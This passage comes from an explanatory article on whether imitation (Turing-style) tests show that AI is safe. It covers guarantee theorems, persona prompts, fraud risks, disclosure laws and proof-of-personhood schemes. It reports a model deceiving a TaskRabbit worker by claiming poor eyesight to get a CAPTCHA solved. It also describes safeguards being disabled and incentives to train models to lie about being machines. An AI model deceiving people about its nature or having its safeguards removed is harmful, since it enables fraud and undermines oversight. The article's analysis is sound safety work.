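Their main theorem covers everything that happens over *t* steps. If a bad event would have had probability *p* with the person in charge throughout, then, leaving out a small correction, its probability with the program in charge is at most

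$$\frac{t^2 s}{\big(\ln \frac{t^2 s}{27p}\big)^3}, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Here |𝒜| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the starting weight of the correct description. The limit applies while that description stays on the shortlist, and the chance that it ever drops off is at most α/*w*.

The limit shrinks towards zero as *p* does, but extremely slowly. With the travel agent's numbers and equal starting weights, it falls below 1 only if *p* is smaller than 1 divided by a number with about 27 billion billion digits. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here about events that a person would cause rarely, although the program did well in the simulation. The guarantee is much stronger for things the person would never do, because *p* is then zero and the program's chance of doing them is at most α/*w*, or about five in a billion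 in this example.

The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The correct description of the person is on the starting list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many real settings, because a computer model of a person is never exact.
- α is well below *w*. Nobody knows *w* for a real person, and the researchers have no general method for estimating it.
- The person stays available to answer questions, which become rarer but may never stop.
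- The world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. A law that makes chatbots identify themselves breaks this assumption on purpose, since people may answer a machine differently.

Today's chatbots don't meet these conditions. They learn from the writing of many people, and they don't hand each uncertain decision back to a person whose behaviour they are copying.

### Why passing a test does not supply the guarantee

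Researchers would need an upper limit on *d* to use even the simple inequality, but judges can provide only a lower limit. For captions, people's verdicts showed that *d* was at least 0.13, and a classifier then raised that lower limit to 0.55. Even if every judge so far has scored at chance, the next one may still find a difference.

A machine could be unsafe even if the best possible judge could barely distinguish it from a human. If *d* were 0.01, that judge would be right 50.5 percent of the time, but the machine could still cause a disaster one time in a hundred. Measuring the judge's accuracy to within half a percentage point would take about 38,000 verdicts. Counting harmful outputs directly is more informative, but it also takes a lot of data. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model produces a harmful output less than once in a million times, researchers would need about three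 million outputs, none of them harmful.

Those outputs would also have to come from situations where safety is at stake. A model might chat about lunch exactly as a student would but behave quite differently once it could move a company's money.

The inequality also compares the machine only with a person, and people lie, steal and lose their temper. Suppose one person in a thousand would cheat a stranger if given the chance. A perfect imitation of a randomly chosen person would then cheat in one conversation in a thousand, or 1,000 victims a day for a service with a million daily conversations. Copying someone unusually honest would help, but an imitation test doesn't check for honesty, because the judge only has to pick the human and has no reason to mark down a convincing liar.

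### Safe behaviour can give a machine away

In Zhang and colleagues' ten live games, GPT-3.5 sometimes apologised, said it was an AI program and declined to discuss politics or how to kill someone. Such a reply loses the game at once. Disclosing that it is an AI and declining a topic are both safe behaviours, but they affect imitation differently.

A model can refuse a harmful request and still pass as human. Many people would also refuse to explain how to kill someone, though they would probably sound alarmed or make a joke. A developer could train a model to refuse in that way and keep the safeguard. But a model that admits to being an AI can't pass with a judge who believes it, however it words the admission.

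After the researchers disabled a model's safeguards in the follow-up, judges no longer identified the machine every time, although switching to a different model may also have contributed. Competing for the highest win rate would give developers a reason to remove safeguards and train their models to lie about being machines.

Other desirable traits can make a model less likely to pass as human. Staying calm when insulted, for example, helped give away the system that imitated a researcher for his friends. A program that stopped to ask for help whenever it was unsure, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, would probably also be easy to recognise as a machine.

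A machine that fails to pass as human can still be dangerous. A program that deleted files at random, for example, would be easy to tell from a person.

### What a pass does show

A model that passes with a persona prompt has shown that it can pose as a person when told to, at least with those judges and for that long. A romance scammer needs the same things as Jones and Bergen's witnesses, such as a plausible job, a home town and a casual way of writing. The scammer also has an easier audience, because the judges knew one of the two witnesses was a machine.

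Zhang and colleagues write that criminals increasingly use AI-generated conversations to make phishing more convincing. In *Can You Spot the Bot?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute goes further and tells business leaders that the study's results make fraud and impersonation "statistically plausible at scale". The results support only part of that claim, because nobody in the study asked judges for money, and a victim has to do more than believe that a caption or a chat came from a person. Still, only people used to be able to sound human, and each could keep up a limited number of conversations. If a program holds 10,000 conversations and one in a thousand ends in a payment, ten people are defrauded.

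Persuasion may depend less on seeming human, since a model that fails an imitation test can still change people's minds. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 percent of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. People recognised it as an AI about three quarters of the time.

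People can also become attached to a chatbot that they know is a machine. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes these products as tools that "simulate human connection" and links their spread to loneliness. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) reports on a law named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after getting harmful advice from ChatGPT. ChatGPT is openly an AI product, so the danger did not depend on its passing as a person. One case is not enough to establish how common such harm is, or how much the human-like style contributed.

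### Why a failed test is poor reassurance

Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate. A company that had tested the model only without a persona might have reported that people could recognise it as an AI, and anyone with the right paragraph of instructions could quickly have shown otherwise.

Testing more prompts helps, but a fraudster may still find one that works. If a tester writes 20 prompts and the model fails with all of them, up to 14 percent of similar prompts could still work, at 95 percent confidence. If the true share were that high, a fraudster who wrote another 20 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. If the model's parameters are public, the fraudster can also train it further or remove its safeguards, so a test of the original version may not cover the one used on victims.

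The pass mark is also wrong for assessing safety. A model that wins 20 percent of its games fails the test, but at that rate a fraudster who used it to contact 10,000 people would deceive 2,000 of them. For a safety assessment, researchers should report the highest win rate they could get with any prompt, how hard they tried to raise it, and how the model did with people who had no reason to be suspicious.

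### Laws that make chatbots identify themselves

Lawmakers have mostly responded with disclosure rules. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

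The EU postponed parts of the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the delay concerned high-risk systems and did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to offer a way of detecting them. These marks are similar to the hidden ones Dennett wanted as a defence against counterfeit people. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement.

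In 2018, California passed a narrower law that banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The state's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a clear notice that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. People injured by a violation can sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

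The law named after Raine, SB 1119, followed in September 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only US law that requires these companies to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Later that month, the governor also signed AB 1609, which covers customer service (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026).

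| Law | When the company must disclose the AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Whenever the system deals directly with people, unless it is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | When a companion chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Whenever a child uses a companion chatbot, with reminders in long conversations | Applies from 1 July 2027 |
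| California AB 1609 | When a customer service representative is a chatbot | Signed 28 September 2026 |

Imitation tests can help estimate how many people would take a system for a human, which matters for both the "obvious" exception in Europe and the "reasonable person" rule in California. Neither rule sets a percentage, so if 70 percent of users realise they are talking to a machine, a court would still have to decide whether the other 30 percent are being reasonable. Results from judges of similar age, like those in Zhang and colleagues' study, would be weak evidence of how children or very old people would respond.

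SB 1119 goes beyond labels by restricting some human-like behaviour. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling children that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion. Companies must also try to prevent it from simulating romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. These rules address attachment, which a notice alone may do little to prevent.

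The same law deletes SB 243's special rules for users known to be minors, including the duty to tell them they are talking to an AI. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so SB 1119, read on its own, seems to leave a six-month gap before its own notice requirement for children applies. The general rule about misleading a reasonable person would still apply during those months.

These laws work best on companies that can be fined or sued. A fraudster who runs a model on a private computer will leave out the notice and can try to remove any hidden mark by paraphrasing the text. Disclosure could even help the fraudster slightly if people come to assume that anything without a label comes from a human.

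### Proving that one is human

Alternatively, people can prove that they are human. Websites have long asked for this with the CAPTCHA, a kind of imitation test with a program as the judge. A Carnegie Mellon team including Luis von Ahn and Manuel Blum built it in 2000 to keep out programs that were opening millions of fake accounts. Users had to read distorted letters, which people could do and programs couldn't.

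A CAPTCHA works only as long as there is a quick task that nearly all people can do and machines can't. Zhang and colleagues expect that as AI improves, it will become even harder to construct answers that only a human would give. A machine can also get a person to do the task. In *Guilty until proven human*, Agrawal recounts how a model hired a worker through TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have poor eyesight.

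Another approach is to check the person once and then rely on the record of that check. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials.
2. The person stores the credential on a phone.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing whose it is.
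4. The website receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site but different on every other site. It can therefore limit each person to one account, and websites can't compare codes to follow someone around the internet.

Requiring a different person's credential for each account would make large numbers of fake accounts expensive. A fraudster who now runs 10,000 of them would need credentials from 10,000 people, which would cost $200,000 if each person rented theirs out for $20. But the issuer would gain a lot of power, since anyone it refused might lose access to much of the internet. People without identity documents or a phone would be most likely to be excluded.

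A credential also shows only that an account belongs to a person. That person can still let a model write every message, and a human scammer can get a credential as easily as anyone else. A credential would not help against a caller who pretends to be someone's daughter in urgent need of money. Hanging up and calling the daughter's usual number is a better defense, and it works against both machines and people.
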